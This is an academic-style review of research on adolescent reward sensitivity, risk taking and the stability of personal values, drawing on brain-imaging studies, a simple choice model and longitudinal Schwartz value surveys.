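| Drive | Rises steadily in girls, unevenly in boys | 0.62 |

The gap between how much people enjoyed winning and how much they enjoyed losing shrank by about 0.14 points with each year of age. Fifteen-year-olds, whose brains responded most strongly, therefore reported a smaller gap than ten-year-olds did. The brain scans support the claim that rewards matter more to teenagers, but the teenagers' own reports do not.

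Questionnaire answers and brain responses were related in some cases. Among participants under 16, those with more drive had a stronger accumbens response, but this result was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Among those aged 16 and over, people who enjoyed winning less also had a weaker response, and in the right accumbens this result remained significant after correction. Schreuders and her colleagues could not show that these associations differed between the two age groups.

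The low consistency of the scans is a bigger problem for studying individuals. An average over hundreds of people can reveal a peak even when each measurement is noisy. But with a consistency of 0.21 to 0.30, one scan is weak evidence of whether a particular girl is more sensitive to reward than her classmates, or will be in two years.

The largest study of this kind comes from IMAGEN, a European project with sites in France, Britain, Ireland and Germany. In *Characterizing reward system neural trajectories from adolescence to young adulthood*, Cao, Ottino-Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) analysed scans of 1,304 people at 14 and 1,241 at 19, taken during the incentive delay task. Only 787 people had usable data at both ages, so part of the comparison is between different people.

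The participants' ventral striatum responded less to the cue for a large reward at 19 than at 14. So did the caudate, thalamus and midbrain, which also take part in reward processing, while parts of the frontal cortex responded more. These changes fit the dual systems model. But the change was more extensive outside the ventral striatum, where the decline reached significance in only three voxels on each side (voxels are the small blocks into which a scan divides the brain), compared with 397 in one strip of the left sensory cortex. The ventral striatum is a much smaller region, though, and a voxel count measures how far an effect extends rather than how strong it is.

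At 14, the participants pressed the button 32 milliseconds faster for a large reward than for none. At 19, they pressed it only 21 milliseconds faster, a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations. But they were faster in every condition at 19, which left them less room to speed up for a reward.

The prizes also differed. For ethical reasons, the researchers gave the fourteen-year-olds an M&M for every five points, while the nineteen-year-olds expected to exchange points for money at an undisclosed rate. Cao and colleagues point out that both groups hurried more when more was at stake, so both cared about winning. But they may not have cared equally, so a weaker response at 19 could be due to an older brain or a less tempting prize.

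### Why imaging studies disagree

Before these two projects, small studies had produced conflicting results. *Adolescents, Adults and Rewards* (Bjork, Smith and colleagues, 2010) compared 24 adolescents with 24 adults, and Cao and colleagues list it among the studies in which adolescents responded less than adults to reward. *Reward, motivation and brain imaging in human healthy participants* summarizes a similar comparison, in which 27 adolescents aged 11 to 14 were less sensitive to the size of the stake than 51 young adults. Some researchers took such findings to mean that teenagers seek thrills to make up for an underactive reward system, which is nearly the opposite of the dual systems model.

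Cao and colleagues blame small samples, differences between tasks, and designs that compared different people at different ages. The tasks probably matter a good deal, because seeing a cue and getting ready to press a button is different from learning that one has won a coin toss. The ventral striatum also becomes more active when people concentrate on a hard task with no reward, so its response to a cue may partly reflect effort.

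In the larger studies, the response to reward falls from the mid-teens to early adulthood. Only the Leiden study supports an earlier rise. IMAGEN scanned people only at 14 and 19, so its results would show the same drop whether the response peaked at 15 or had been falling steadily since age 8.

Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Frontostriatal Networks Undergo Functional Specialization During Adolescence*, studied connections between brain regions rather than responses. In animals, the lower part of the striatum works mainly with brain areas that process reward, and the upper part with areas that exercise control. The researchers scanned young people repeatedly at rest and measured which regions' activity rose and fell together. With age, the lower striatum became more closely coupled with reward areas and less with control areas, while the upper striatum did the reverse. These changes accompanied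 improvements in decision making and control of behaviour. The findings fit less easily with the idea that the reward system outpaces the control system during adolescence. The two networks start out partly mixed and become more specialized, and a more specialized reward network seems to help people choose well.

### Risk taking in the laboratory and in life

Whether studies find that teenagers take more risks depends heavily on whether they measure behavior in real life or in the laboratory. *Heightened adolescent risk-taking?*, a review by Ivy Defoe and colleagues, notes that surveys consistently show a disproportionate amount of real-life risk taking in adolescence. In 2015 Defoe and her colleagues published the first meta-analysis of laboratory experiments on the subject. They defined adolescence as ages 11 to 19 and counted a choice as risky if its possible outcomes varied more than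 those of the alternative, whether or not it was foolish.

They expressed each comparison as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, with an adjustment for small samples.

| Comparison | g |
|---|---|
| Adolescents and adults | 0.37 |
| Early and later adolescents | 0.15 |
| Early adolescents and children | 0.04 |
| All adolescents and children | 0.00 |

A positive figure means that the first group took more risks. The average adolescent took more risks than about 64 per cent of adults, but no more than the average child. In the laboratory, risk taking declines as people grow up, without the adolescent peak that the dual systems model was built to explain. When the task offered an option with a guaranteed result, adolescents took fewer risks than children.

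The University of Amsterdam's *Risk exposure explaining age differences in risk taking* (2021) reports that adolescents aged 11 to 13 take more risks in the laboratory than those aged 14 to 19, but fewer outside it. Defoe and her colleagues attribute this to differences in exposure to opportunities for risk. A ten-year-old rarely has access to a car, alcohol or an unsupervised evening, while a seventeen-year-old often has all three. An experiment that gives both the same opportunity removes this difference in access. On this account, much of the rise in risk taking during the teenage years comes from new opportunities to act on inclinations they already had.

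Opportunity can't fully explain adolescent risk taking, because adults have at least as many opportunities as teenagers and take fewer risks both inside and outside the laboratory. Nor does it obviously explain the rise in sensation seeking found by questionnaires that ask what people would like to do. Steinberg and an international team questioned people aged 10 to 30 around the world. *Parenting, Adolescent Sensation Seeking, and Subsequent Substance Use* reports that they found sensation seeking rose through adolescence, peaked at around 19 and then declined. Self-regulation rose more slowly and levelled off in the mid-twenties.

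Studies disagree about the age at which sensation seeking peaks. *An Evaluation of Dual Systems Theories of Adolescent Delinquency*, which followed one cohort from age 11 to 20, reports that both sensation seeking and delinquency peaked at 15, four years earlier than in the international survey. Self-regulation in that cohort dipped in mid-adolescence, although the dual systems model holds that it improves throughout. A dip would make a burst of delinquency easier to explain, but weaker restraint would then account for part of the burst, and less of it would need to come from stronger wants.

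### Feedback and friends

Bernd Figner and colleagues (2009) compared adolescents and adults on a card game in which each card a player turns over either adds to her winnings or ends the round with a loss. In the "hot" version, she turns cards one at a time and sees each result. In the "cold" version, she decides in advance how many to turn and learns the results only later. Adolescents took more risks than adults in the hot version but equal risks in the cold version. The meta-analysis also found that adolescents took more risks than adults on tasks that gave immediate feedback.

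Being with peers also increases risk taking. Margo Gardner and Steinberg (2005) had 306 people play a driving game in which they decided how long to keep moving after a traffic light turned yellow. The players were 13 to 16, 18 to 22, or at least 24 years old, and the researchers randomly assigned them to play alone or with two others their own age. People who played in company took more risks and paid more attention to the benefits of risky acts than to the drawbacks. The effect was stronger in the two younger groups than in the oldest.

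In 2011 Jason Chein and colleagues tested the same idea in a brain scanner, with friends watching from the next room. Only the adolescents showed more activity in the ventral striatum and other reward areas when their friends were watching, and that activity predicted how many risks they then took. The study was small, but it suggests a plausible link between the presence of friends, reward activity and risk taking. Adolescents also spend more of their time with friends than children or adults do, so even if friends had the same effect at every age, adolescents would take more risks.

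### Critics of the model

In *Beyond stereotypes of adolescent risk taking* (2017), Daniel Romer and colleagues object that the dual systems model conflates sensation seeking with acting without thinking. Both peak in adolescence, but only acting without thinking is associated with poor working memory. A girl who plans a climbing trip for months and checks her ropes is seeking sensation, but her self-control is intact, so the two are not out of balance. Romer and colleagues therefore see exploration as a normal part of development, and weak control as a problem for only some teenagers.

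Steinberg and his supporters can answer that their model already treats sensation seeking and impulse control as separate traits that develop on different timetables, which is why his studies measure both. That is fair, but it leaves them with only the weaker claim that each trait contributes to risk taking. Romer's distinction is more useful for the question about values. Sensation seeking could at least be something a person wants, whereas a boy who throws a stone without thinking may never have wanted to break the window.

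Jennifer Pfeifer and Nicholas Allen argued in 2012 that the model of two opposed systems had become too simple to fit the data, since a stronger striatal response does not reliably go with more risk taking. Later IMAGEN results support this. *Blunted ventral striatal responses to anticipated rewards foreshadow problematic drug use* reports that among novelty-seeking fourteen-year-olds, a weak striatal response to an anticipated reward, together with impaired prefrontal control, preceded drug problems. Cao and colleagues compared participants who became hazardous drinkers between the ages of 14 and 19 with those who did not. They found no difference in how the two groups' brain responses to reward changed, only in how their reward networks were connected.

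Strang and colleagues defended the model a year after Pfeifer and Allen's critique. They attributed risk taking to strong reward sensitivity combined with immature control, so no single measurement of the striatum has to predict it. This account can fit the drug result, where control was also impaired, but only by allowing that the reward system may be underactive in some of the teenagers who come to most harm. Borchers, Antonacci and colleagues (2026) looked beyond the striatum in *Longitudinal development of the anterior insula-nucleus accumbens white matter pathway through adolescence*. They followed 196 young people and found that the development of the fibres linking the accumbens with the insula, a region involved in judging risk, predicted risk taking in early adulthood.

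Eva Telzer accepts that the adolescent striatum is sensitive but disputes that this is mainly a danger. She and her colleagues followed 32 adolescents for a year and reported in 2013 that those whose ventral striatum responded more to helping others went on to take fewer risks. Schreuders and colleagues cite her for the view that novelty seeking leads teenagers to new friendships. A study of learning also supports her position. When the Leiden volunteers had to work out a sorting rule from feedback, striatal sensitivity to informative feedback peaked between ages 17 and 20, and greater sensitivity in the upper parts of the striatum was associated with better learning.

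Defenders of the model can accept all of this. Steinberg himself has written about positive risks, such as trying out for a sports team or joining a protest, and a teenager who responds strongly to reward should take more of those too. But if the same sensitivity can lead one teenager to a protest and another to a drinking party, it affects how hard they pursue what they care about without determining what that is.

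### A model of a risky choice

A small model shows why risk taking is such poor evidence about wants. Suppose a boy is deciding whether to climb onto the school roof. If it goes well, he gains his friends' admiration, worth G. If it goes badly, he loses L. He believes that it will go well with probability p, and w is the weight that he puts on rewards. The attraction of the climb, compared with staying on the ground, is

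U = w·p·G − (1−p)·L

People don't always pick the more attractive option, so the model turns U into a chance of taking the risk:

chance = 1/(1 + exp(−βU))

Here β measures how consistently he follows his own assessment. If β is large, he nearly always does what U favours, and if it is close to zero, he chooses almost at random.

If G and L are both 10, p is 0.5, w is 1 and β is 0.5, the hoped-for gain is 1 × 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the feared loss is 0.5 × 10 = 5. They cancel, so U is 0 and the chance is 50 per cent. Two different changes raise that chance by the same amount.

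| Change in the boy | U | Chance of climbing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 − 5 = 0 | 50% |
| Reward weight w rises to 1.4 | 7 − 5 = 2 | 73% |
| Believed chance of success p rises to 0.6 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 73% |

An observer who only counts climbs can't tell the second row from the third. In the second row, he wants the reward more. In the third, he wants what he wanted before but has become more confident, perhaps because he has grown taller or watched a friend do it.

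Carelessness, meaning a lower β, can also make him climb more often. Suppose he puts the climb's chance of success, p, at 0.4, and w is back at 1. U is then −2, and with β at 0.5 he climbs 27 per cent of the time. If β drops to 0.1, he climbs 45 per cent of the time, although he still thinks the climb is a bad idea and what he wants has not changed.

Even a rise in w, the weight on reward, is ambiguous, because the model multiplies w by G, the value of the prize. A weight of 1.4 on a prize worth 10 gives the same result as a weight of 1 on a prize worth 14. The boy may have become keener on rewards in general and still want the same things, or what he wants may have changed, so that he cares more about his friends' admiration but no more than before about money or chocolate.

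### Telling wants from beliefs

Experimenters can separate these explanations by changing one part of the gamble at a time. The two boys each climb 73 per cent of the time, one because w is 1.4 and the other because p is 0.6. If the loss doubles to 20, U falls to 7 − 10 = −3 for the first boy, who then climbs 18 per cent of the time, and to 6 − 8 = −2 for the second, who climbs 27 per cent of the time. The second boy is less deterred because he thinks the loss is less likely. With enough choices at different stakes, a researcher can estimate w and p from these differences.

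It is simpler to tell players the odds, for example by showing them a wheel on which four-fifths of the area wins. Everyone then starts with the same information, so any remaining age difference is more likely to come from wants or carelessness. If the age difference appears only when players have to discover the odds for themselves, beliefs and learning are the likelier cause. Repeating an identical choice helps to measure β, since a careless player's answers will vary. Researchers can also offer different prizes, such as money, food or praise, to test whether an appetite is for rewards in general or for a particular kind.

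Experiments suggest that the desire for reward explains only part of adolescent risk taking. Tim Rakow and colleagues (2010) found that children took more risks than adolescents when the researchers described the odds, but that the two groups took equal risks when they had to learn the odds from experience. Agnieszka Tymula and colleagues (2012) offered adolescents and adults lotteries with known odds and others with partly hidden odds. The adolescents were, if anything, more cautious than the adults when the odds were known, but more willing to gamble when they were partly hidden. This looks more like curiosity or optimism about the unknown odds than a general desire for reward.

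*Impaired learning to dissociate advantageous and disadvantageous risky choices in adolescents* comes closest to fitting the whole choice model. Its participants had to learn from experience which gambles paid. The adolescents chose worse than the adults, largely because they updated their expectations more crudely and chose more randomly. In this report's terms, their estimate of p was worse and their β was lower. Unlike the adults, they also overvalued the highest rewards, so w may have been higher too. However, many participants of every age did not learn from experience at all and seemed to believe that a run of losses made a win more likely, which complicates the analysis.

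Van Duijvenvoorde et al. (2015) used the hot card game to separate how a gamble's average payoff affects choice from how the spread of its outcomes does. Sensitivity to the average payoff increased steadily from childhood to adulthood, with no adolescent peak. Aversion to a wide spread also increased with age on average, but adolescents differed greatly from one another and some preferred a wide spread, so the average describes many of them poorly.

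These games do not show players the odds of getting drunk safely or of driving home unhurt. *The Effect of Pubertal Status on Self‐Regulation of Behavior and Executive Functions*, a 2025 review, notes that adolescents may lack the knowledge to appreciate a risk, in which case taking it reflects ignorance. Others understand the risk and go to great lengths to take it, which looks like evidence of what they want.

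### A stronger pull and a change of values

Even if w does rise for some years and then fall, the person's values may not have changed, since a value has to hold across situations. A hungry shopper who buys more food than she planned has not come to value food more in her life. The adolescents in Figner's study took no more risks than adults when they decided in advance. Gardner and Steinberg's players behaved differently depending on who was in the room, and an afternoon with other people does not change anyone's values. This evidence suggests that much of the extra pull comes from the situation.

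Hunger passes in an hour, however, while a raised appetite for reward may last from age 12 to 25. It can also shape decisions that a teenager makes calmly. Suppose she works all summer to pay for a motorcycle, knowing the accident figures, and chooses friends who also like speed. If excitement matters to her at work, at home and in her plans, it is one of her values by the definition used here. If she then sells the motorcycle at 26, she will have held a real value for a decade and lost it.

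The stronger pull of rewards therefore counts as a change in values only if it reaches a person's calm judgements and long-term plans. The Leiden questionnaires had a consistency of about 0.6, which suggests that drive and fun seeking are more than passing moods. But, like a rank-order correlation, that figure can't show whether excitement rose above safety or friendship in any one person's priorities.

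If every kind of reward became more attractive by the same proportion, a teenager who preferred music to football would still prefer music, but she would give more weight to gains than before and risk more of her safety for either. Her priorities would change, but she would not acquire a new drive. Hormones may be part of the cause. The change is also smaller than teenagers' risky behaviour suggests, because opportunity, company, ignorance and carelessness also lead them to take more risks without changing what they want.

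## Whether teenagers' stated values change

Psychologists can ask teenagers directly what matters to them instead of inferring it from the risks they take. Over the past decade or so, several teams have given the same young people the same values questionnaire year after year. Their results are the most direct evidence on whether values change substantially in adolescence. Nearly all of these teams use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values.

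### Schwartz's circle of values

In 1992 Schwartz proposed that people in every culture recognise the same ten basic values and differ in how they rank them. Each value is a broad goal that can guide many kinds of behaviour.

| Value | What the person wants | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | To think and act independently | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty and excitement | Openness to change |
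| Hedonism | Pleasure | Openness to change, partly self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success that others recognise | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability | Conservation |
| Conformity | To obey rules and avoid upsetting others | Conservation |
| Tradition | To keep the customs of family, culture or religion | Conservation |
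| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to them | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

The ten values form a circle, so universalism at the bottom of the table is next to self-direction at the top. Neighbouring values are easy to pursue together, while values on opposite sides conflict. A pupil who always does what others expect will find it hard to be original as well, which is why conservation lies opposite openness to change. Self-enhancement lies opposite self-transcendence for a similar reason. Researchers describe openness to change and self-enhancement as self-focused, and conservation and self-transcendence as other-focused. Schwartz later divided the ten values into 19 narrower ones, separating, for example, power over people from power over resources.

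People's answers follow this pattern. Those who care more than their peers about power usually care less than their peers about universalism, and hundreds of studies in many cultures have found roughly the same circle. Döring, Daniel and Knafo-Noam (2015), in *Value Development from Middle Childhood to Early Adulthood*, conclude that seven-year-olds already distinguish the same ten values as adults. If so, a teenager who comes to prize independence is giving more weight to something she already valued as a child. A new interest in sex would appear in these studies, if at all, as a higher score for hedonism.

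### How children and teenagers report their values

Young children struggle to rate abstract goals, so researchers show them behaviour instead. In the Picture-Based Value Survey, a child sees 20 captioned pictures, two for each value, and sorts them from very important to not at all important. Another survey, suitable from age 5, uses 21 short animations. The child watches five at a time and picks the ones most and least like her, until she has compared every clip with every other.

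Researchers usually measure teenagers' values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire. One common version describes 40 people in a sentence or two each, including one who likes taking risks and is always looking for adventure. The teenager rates how similar she is to each person on a scale from 1 to 6, and the researchers infer her values from the people she says she resembles.

Some people rate every value highly, so researchers subtract each person's average rating from each of their ratings. The adjusted scores show relative importance, so one value can rise only if others fall. Suppose a girl rates hedonism 5 at both 15 and 18, but her average rating rises from 4 to 4.5 because she cares more about politics and her career. Her adjusted score for hedonism drops from 1 to 0.5, although she may like pleasure as much as ever. This is a sensible way to study priorities, which are also relative,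 but a fall in a published score doesn't necessarily mean that teenagers care less about that value.

### From 7 to 12

In *The Stability and Change of Value Structure and Priorities in Childhood*, Cieciuch, Davidov and Algesheimer (2016) questioned 801 Polish children, aged 7 to 11 at the start, three times at yearly intervals. On average, the children came to value openness to change more and conservation less. Self-transcendence rose, dipped and rose again with age, while self-enhancement fell, rose and fell again. Rank-order stability was moderate, and Döring and colleagues note that it increased between 7 and 11.

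Openness to change also rises in other studies of young children. In *Middle childhood development in personal values*, Daniel, Misgav and Chomsky (2024) report that it rose steadily in 298 children questioned every year from age 7, while conservation and self-enhancement fell. In *Children's personal values and their behavior in the classroom*, a Swiss study of the first years of primary school, self-enhancement scores fell from −0.38 to −0.79 over four rounds of questions, a drop of about 0.6 of the standard deviation in the first round.

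In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adolescence*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) surveyed 382 pupils six times over two years, starting at age 10, when puberty begins for many children. Self-direction and hedonism rose most, by about a third of a standard deviation, enough to put the average pupil at the end above roughly 63 per cent of pupils at the start. Self-enhancement also rose, and tradition fell slightly. The other conservation values and self-transcendence did not change. Rank-order stability over the two years, corrected for measurement error, ranged from 0.39 for hedonism to 0.77 for power.

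The researchers also measured ipsative stability by correlating each pupil's ranking of the ten values with the same pupil's ranking two years later. The correlation was at least 0.85 for three-quarters of the pupils, who kept nearly the same order of priorities, and 0.12 or less for one in twenty, whose order changed almost completely.

Openness to change starts to rise at about 7, so its rise in the early teens continues a trend from childhood. The rise in self-enhancement is more likely to be specific to adolescence, because self-enhancement tends to fall in the early school years and then rises from about 10. The Swiss children's fall in self-enhancement was larger, in standard deviations, than any of the rises between 10 and 12. Comparisons between studies that used different questions are rough, but these results suggest that average values already change before puberty.

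### From 14 to 18

In *Value Development during Adolescence* (2018), Daniel and Benish-Weisman followed 520 pupils at four schools in northern Israel, 45 per cent of them Jewish and the rest Arab citizens of Israel. The pupils answered the portrait questionnaire once a year for four years, from an average age of nearly 14 to just over 16.

The average score for power rose by about 0.09 points a year on the six-point scale, and the score for tradition fell by 0.08. Self-direction rose by 0.07 a year among the Jewish pupils but did not change among the Arab pupils. None of the other seven values changed significantly on average. The shifts were small; over the whole study, the average score for power rose by about a quarter of a point.

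The researchers also fitted a straight line through each pupil's scores. The line sloped upward for power in 80 per cent of pupils and downward for benevolence in 66 per cent. These percentages can overstate the change because they count any slope, however slight. Achievement rose for 85 per cent of pupils, but the average rise was too small to be statistically significant, so most of those lines must have been nearly flat.

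Rank-order stability increased as the pupils got older. The average correlation between one year and the next rose from 0.46 to 0.59 among Jewish pupils and from 0.29 to 0.34 among Arab pupils. Daniel and Benish-Weisman suggest that values may take longer to settle in a minority whose members have to reconcile conflicting expectations.

The pupils' average ranking of values was very stable, with correlations of 0.95 or more between years. But these correlations compare group averages, so individual pupils could have changed their priorities in ways that cancelled out. The pupils' average ranking correlated at only 0.34 to 0.54 with that of adults in the general population of the same ethnic group, mainly because the pupils ranked hedonism much higher. That gap did not close between the ages of 14 and 16.

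In *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (2026) followed 465 high-school students, three-quarters of them boys, from age 15 to 18 and questioned them four times about all 19 of Schwartz's narrower values. Power over other people and concern for nature became relatively more important to the students, while benevolence, hedonism, stimulation and face (concern for one's public image) became less so.

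Rank-order stability over the three years ranged from 0.30 for freedom to decide one's own actions to 0.56 for obeying rules. How much a teenager values independence relative to their peers at fifteen is therefore a poor guide to where they will stand at eighteen.

Each student's ranking of the 19 values correlated at 0.66, on average, with the same student's ranking three years later. Part of that correlation arises because most people everywhere rank benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, so even two strangers' rankings tend to agree. Subtracting the average ranking leaves only how each student differs from the others, and the correlation for those differences was 0.45. A student's distinctive priorities at 15 therefore accounted for about a fifth of the variation in distinctive priorities at 18.

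The two figures aren't comparable enough to show that priorities are steadier at 10 to 12, when most pupils' rankings correlated at 0.85 or more, than at 15 to 18. The older students' rankings covered 19 values instead of ten, narrower values are harder to measure well, and the older students had three years in which to change instead of two.

### Hedonism and the peak in reward sensitivity

Hedonism and stimulation declined between 15 and 18, much as the brain's response to winning in the Leiden scans peaked at about 15 and then shrank. The results at earlier ages fit too, since hedonism rose between 10 and 12 and, among the Israeli pupils, neither value changed on average between 14 and 16. Together, the three studies suggest that hedonism rises, levels off and then declines. The pupils answered in ordinary lessons with no prize at stake, so the early rise in hedonism is some evidence that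 the pull of reward does affect calm judgement.

Between 15 and 18, teenagers' desire for power over others rose while their hedonism fell. If a single appetite for reward explained these changes, all the values that promise rewards should rise and fall together. Benevolence also fell, and a weaker response to winning coins doesn't obviously explain why teenagers would care less about friends, unless they found helping friends rewarding, as Telzer's work suggests some do.

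The timing also matches less closely than it seems to. In Leiden, enjoyment of winning over losing fell steadily from age 8, including at the ages when hedonism rose in the younger pupils. Sensation seeking peaked at about 19 in Steinberg's international survey, but the taste for stimulation in the 2026 study was already declining before 18. Because the scores are relative, hedonism may have dropped only because other things came to matter more. Only a study that scans and questions the same teenagers could settle whether the two curves are related.

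### Correcting for unreliable answers

Questionnaire answers are quite noisy. Adults' values are unlikely to change much in two months, yet adults' scores from two sittings two months apart correlate at only 0.75 to 0.87, according to Döring and colleagues. Low rank-order stability in teenagers could therefore mean that their values change, or just that they answer inconsistently.

The reliability of a score is the share of the differences between people that reflects something real and not noise. If researchers know it, they can estimate how strongly the underlying values correlate:

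corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(first reliability × second reliability)

With an observed correlation of 0.50 and a reliability of 0.70 both times, the corrected correlation is 0.50/0.70, or about 0.71. To see what this means for individuals, take someone who cares more than the median person about a value. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance that she is still above the median at the second measurement is

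1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation and the angle is in radians.

| Correlation | Chance of staying above the median |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.50, as observed | 67% |
| 0.71, after correction | 75% |
| 1 | 100% |

Of 50 pupils who start above the median, about 17 appear to drop below it. Correcting for noise reduces that to about 12, or nearly a quarter of the 50.

In the Israeli study, reliability averaged 0.69. Dividing by that figure to correct for measurement error raises the Jewish pupils' year-to-year correlations from 0.46 and 0.59 to about 0.67 and 0.86, and the Arab pupils' from 0.29 and 0.34 to about 0.42 and 0.49. However, eight of the ten values became more reliable as the pupils grew older, so part of the growth in stability may come from better measurement. Reliability would have had to rise from about 0.60 to 0.77 to explain the whole increase in the Jewish pupils'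 correlations.

The correction can be too large. Researchers usually estimate reliability from how well the questions about one value agree with each other, so a broad value can get a low estimate even if people answer every question carefully. Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Values Across the Lifespan*, used a short questionnaire with two questions per value. For security, where one question concerned being organized and the other a stable government, reliability was 0.29. Dividing an observed correlation of 0.50 by 0.29 gives 1.72, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. Using the adults' two-month correlations instead gives a smaller correction. With 0.81, the middle of their range, 0.50 becomes 0.62 and the chance of staying above the median is 71 per cent.

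### Whose values change most

Some young people's values fit together better than others'. A teenager who rates obedience and independence equally high, or who strongly values success but has no interest in status, departs from Schwartz's circle. In *Value incoherence precedes value change*, Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024) tested whether such departures precede changes in values. They pooled 13 samples from six countries, with 7,126 children and adolescents who had reported their values at least twice.

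For each sample, the researchers mapped the ten values and every participant together, placing people close to the values they prized. They judged a participant's values to be less coherent the worse the map fit her answers. They then measured how much each participant's values changed, using either the largest change in any one value or the spread of changes across all ten.

Participants with less coherent values changed their values more. The pooled correlations between incoherence and change were between 0.29 and 0.40 when the researchers measured coherence against the pattern in each participant's own sample, and between 0.15 and 0.20 when they measured it against Schwartz's theoretical circle. Age made almost no difference to this link, which seems to work much the same way at 7 as at 14. Only one of 16 comparisons between age groups was significant, and with that many tests, one could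 easily be significant by chance.

Noise could produce some of this correlation. A bored pupil who ticks boxes at random will seem to have incoherent values in the first year and different values in the second, even if her values haven't changed. Nine of the samples include three or more survey rounds, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Even a correlation of 0.40 leaves 84 per cent of the variation in change unexplained.

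Values may become somewhat less coherent as adolescence begins. *Development of Intra-Individual Value Structures in Middle-Childhood* (Daniel, Döring and Cieciuch, 2022) compared 4,615 children aged 6 to 12 in 12 countries and found that values were most coherent at ages 9 and 10. Repeated surveys of 629 Polish children showed the same pattern. In the 13 pooled samples, by contrast, the older groups' values were more coherent on the whole. But those age groups are hard to compare, because teenagers answered the portrait questionnaire and most younger children answered a survey with pictures or animations.

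Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, surveyed 2,875 Australians twice, two years apart, and found that a value is usually more stable in people who consider it important. For wealth, the estimated correlation between the two surveys was 0.92 around the 80th percentile of importance but 0.25 around the 20th. If the pattern also held for teenagers, it would matter more than the previous finding to the dispute about whether people keep their values, because a person who changes only in things she never much cared about has kept what mattered to her. But the participants were between 18 and 75, with an average age of 54, and Lake and colleagues propose testing adolescents next.

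The percentiles also compare people with one another on a single value, so the figure for wealth describes people who prize it more than most others do, whether or not it is their own most important value. The result therefore doesn't establish that people's most important values are the most stable. Benevolence and security, which ranked highest in the sample as a whole, were exceptions to the pattern. The scoring may also exaggerate the pattern. Scores ran from 0.25 to 4, with 1 for a value that a person picked as most and least important equally often, so the scale is wider above 1 than below it. This can raise the estimates for high scorers even if everyone is equally consistent. Lake and colleagues found a similar pattern with ordinary ratings, but for the relation between neighbouring values, not for one value over time.

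### Self-report and the meaning of the questions

All the studies of young people rely on self-reports, and teenagers may give answers that make them look good or repeat last year's answers out of habit. Ratings by other people offer a partial check. *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* compared people's ratings of their own values with ratings by others who knew them, and the others' ratings were no less stable over three years. This is evidence against the idea that values look stable only because people keep a flattering view of themselves, although acquaintances can also keep an old impression.

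The portrait questionnaire has its own weakness. Teenagers rate how much they resemble someone, which may not reflect what they want. A girl can resemble an adventurer because she wants excitement or because her friends keep persuading her to join them. If opportunities for adventure grow between 12 and 17, some teenagers will report more resemblance without wanting adventure any more than before. Conversely, a shy boy may long for adventure and still say that the adventurer is nothing like him.

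The meaning of the questions can also change for a person as she grows up. Döring and colleagues point out that young children describe themselves in concrete terms and only gradually generalise from particular skills and goals. An eight-year-old who wants to make her own decisions may be thinking about how to decorate her bedroom. At 16 she may mean that she will choose her own religion. If she gives independence the same rating at both ages, her score is stable even though she now wants much more of it. Her score could also rise merely because she reads more into the question.

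Researchers can partly test whether the questions change meaning as pupils get older. Daniel and Benish-Weisman checked that, from year to year, each question was related to its value in the same way and pupils who held that value equally strongly gave the same average answer. The portrait questionnaire passed both checks. These checks can detect a question whose meaning drifts away from the others, but not a shift in meaning that affects all the questions together. They also can't link the picture surveys used in childhood to the portrait questionnaire used in adolescence, because few children answer both. Change between ages 9 and 14 is therefore harder to measure than change between 14 and 16, although children's capabilities grow more over the longer period.

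Averaging answers to several questions can also hide changes. Gvirtz and colleagues analysed answers from 80,814 people aged 18 to 75 and found that answers to two questions meant to measure the same value sometimes showed quite different patterns with age. The average score for security, for example, could stay flat across ages even if concern for order rose and interest in stable government fell.

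### Teenagers and adults compared

Rank-order stability falls as the interval between measurements gets longer, so teenagers and adults have to be compared over similar periods. The figures below are averages across values unless shown as a range, and the Israeli and Dutch figures are uncorrected.

| Interval | Teenagers | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| One year | Jewish pupils, 0.46 rising to 0.59; Arab pupils, 0.29 rising to 0.34 | Dutch adults, 0.53 to 0.55 |
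| Three years | Students from 15 to 18, 0.30 to 0.56 depending on the value | Dutch adults, 0.53 |
| Four years | | People in their twenties, 0.69 and then 0.77 |

The Dutch figures come from *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022), which followed 1,599 people for 12 years. From one year to the next, the Jewish pupils' values were about as stable as those of the Dutch adults, and the Arab pupils' values were clearly less stable. Over three years, the older students' most stable values matched the Dutch average, and the rest were less stable. *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) also describes the values of 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 as highly stable over three years.

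In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues found that values were more stable in adults. They gave the portrait questionnaire to 270 people aged 20 to 28 three times, four years apart. Their figures of 0.69 and 0.77 are well above those for the students of 15 to 18, even though the interval was a year longer. They are also well above the Dutch figures for a single year, which suggests that questionnaires and methods of analysis can matter as much as age. The studies that used the portrait questionnaire are the most comparable, and they suggest that values settle considerably around the end of the teens.

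On this evidence, the premise about values in the objection from adolescence is true but weaker than it first sounds. Teenagers reorder their values more than adults do, and many have priorities at 18 that nobody could have predicted from their answers at 15. But the average shifts are mostly small, and the closest thing to wholesale rearrangement appeared in one pupil in twenty between the ages of 10 and 12. Teenagers' average questionnaire answers therefore don't show that adolescence overturns what people care about.

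Much of the remaining difference between teenagers and adults may come from when they were born rather than from growing up. A study that compares people of different ages at one moment also compares people born in different decades. In the Dutch sample, the youngest generation valued hedonism more than any other generation did, yet the value people placed on it barely changed as they aged over the 12 years. If the same is true in Israel, part of the difference between the pupils' ranking and the general population's will remain when the pupils are 40.

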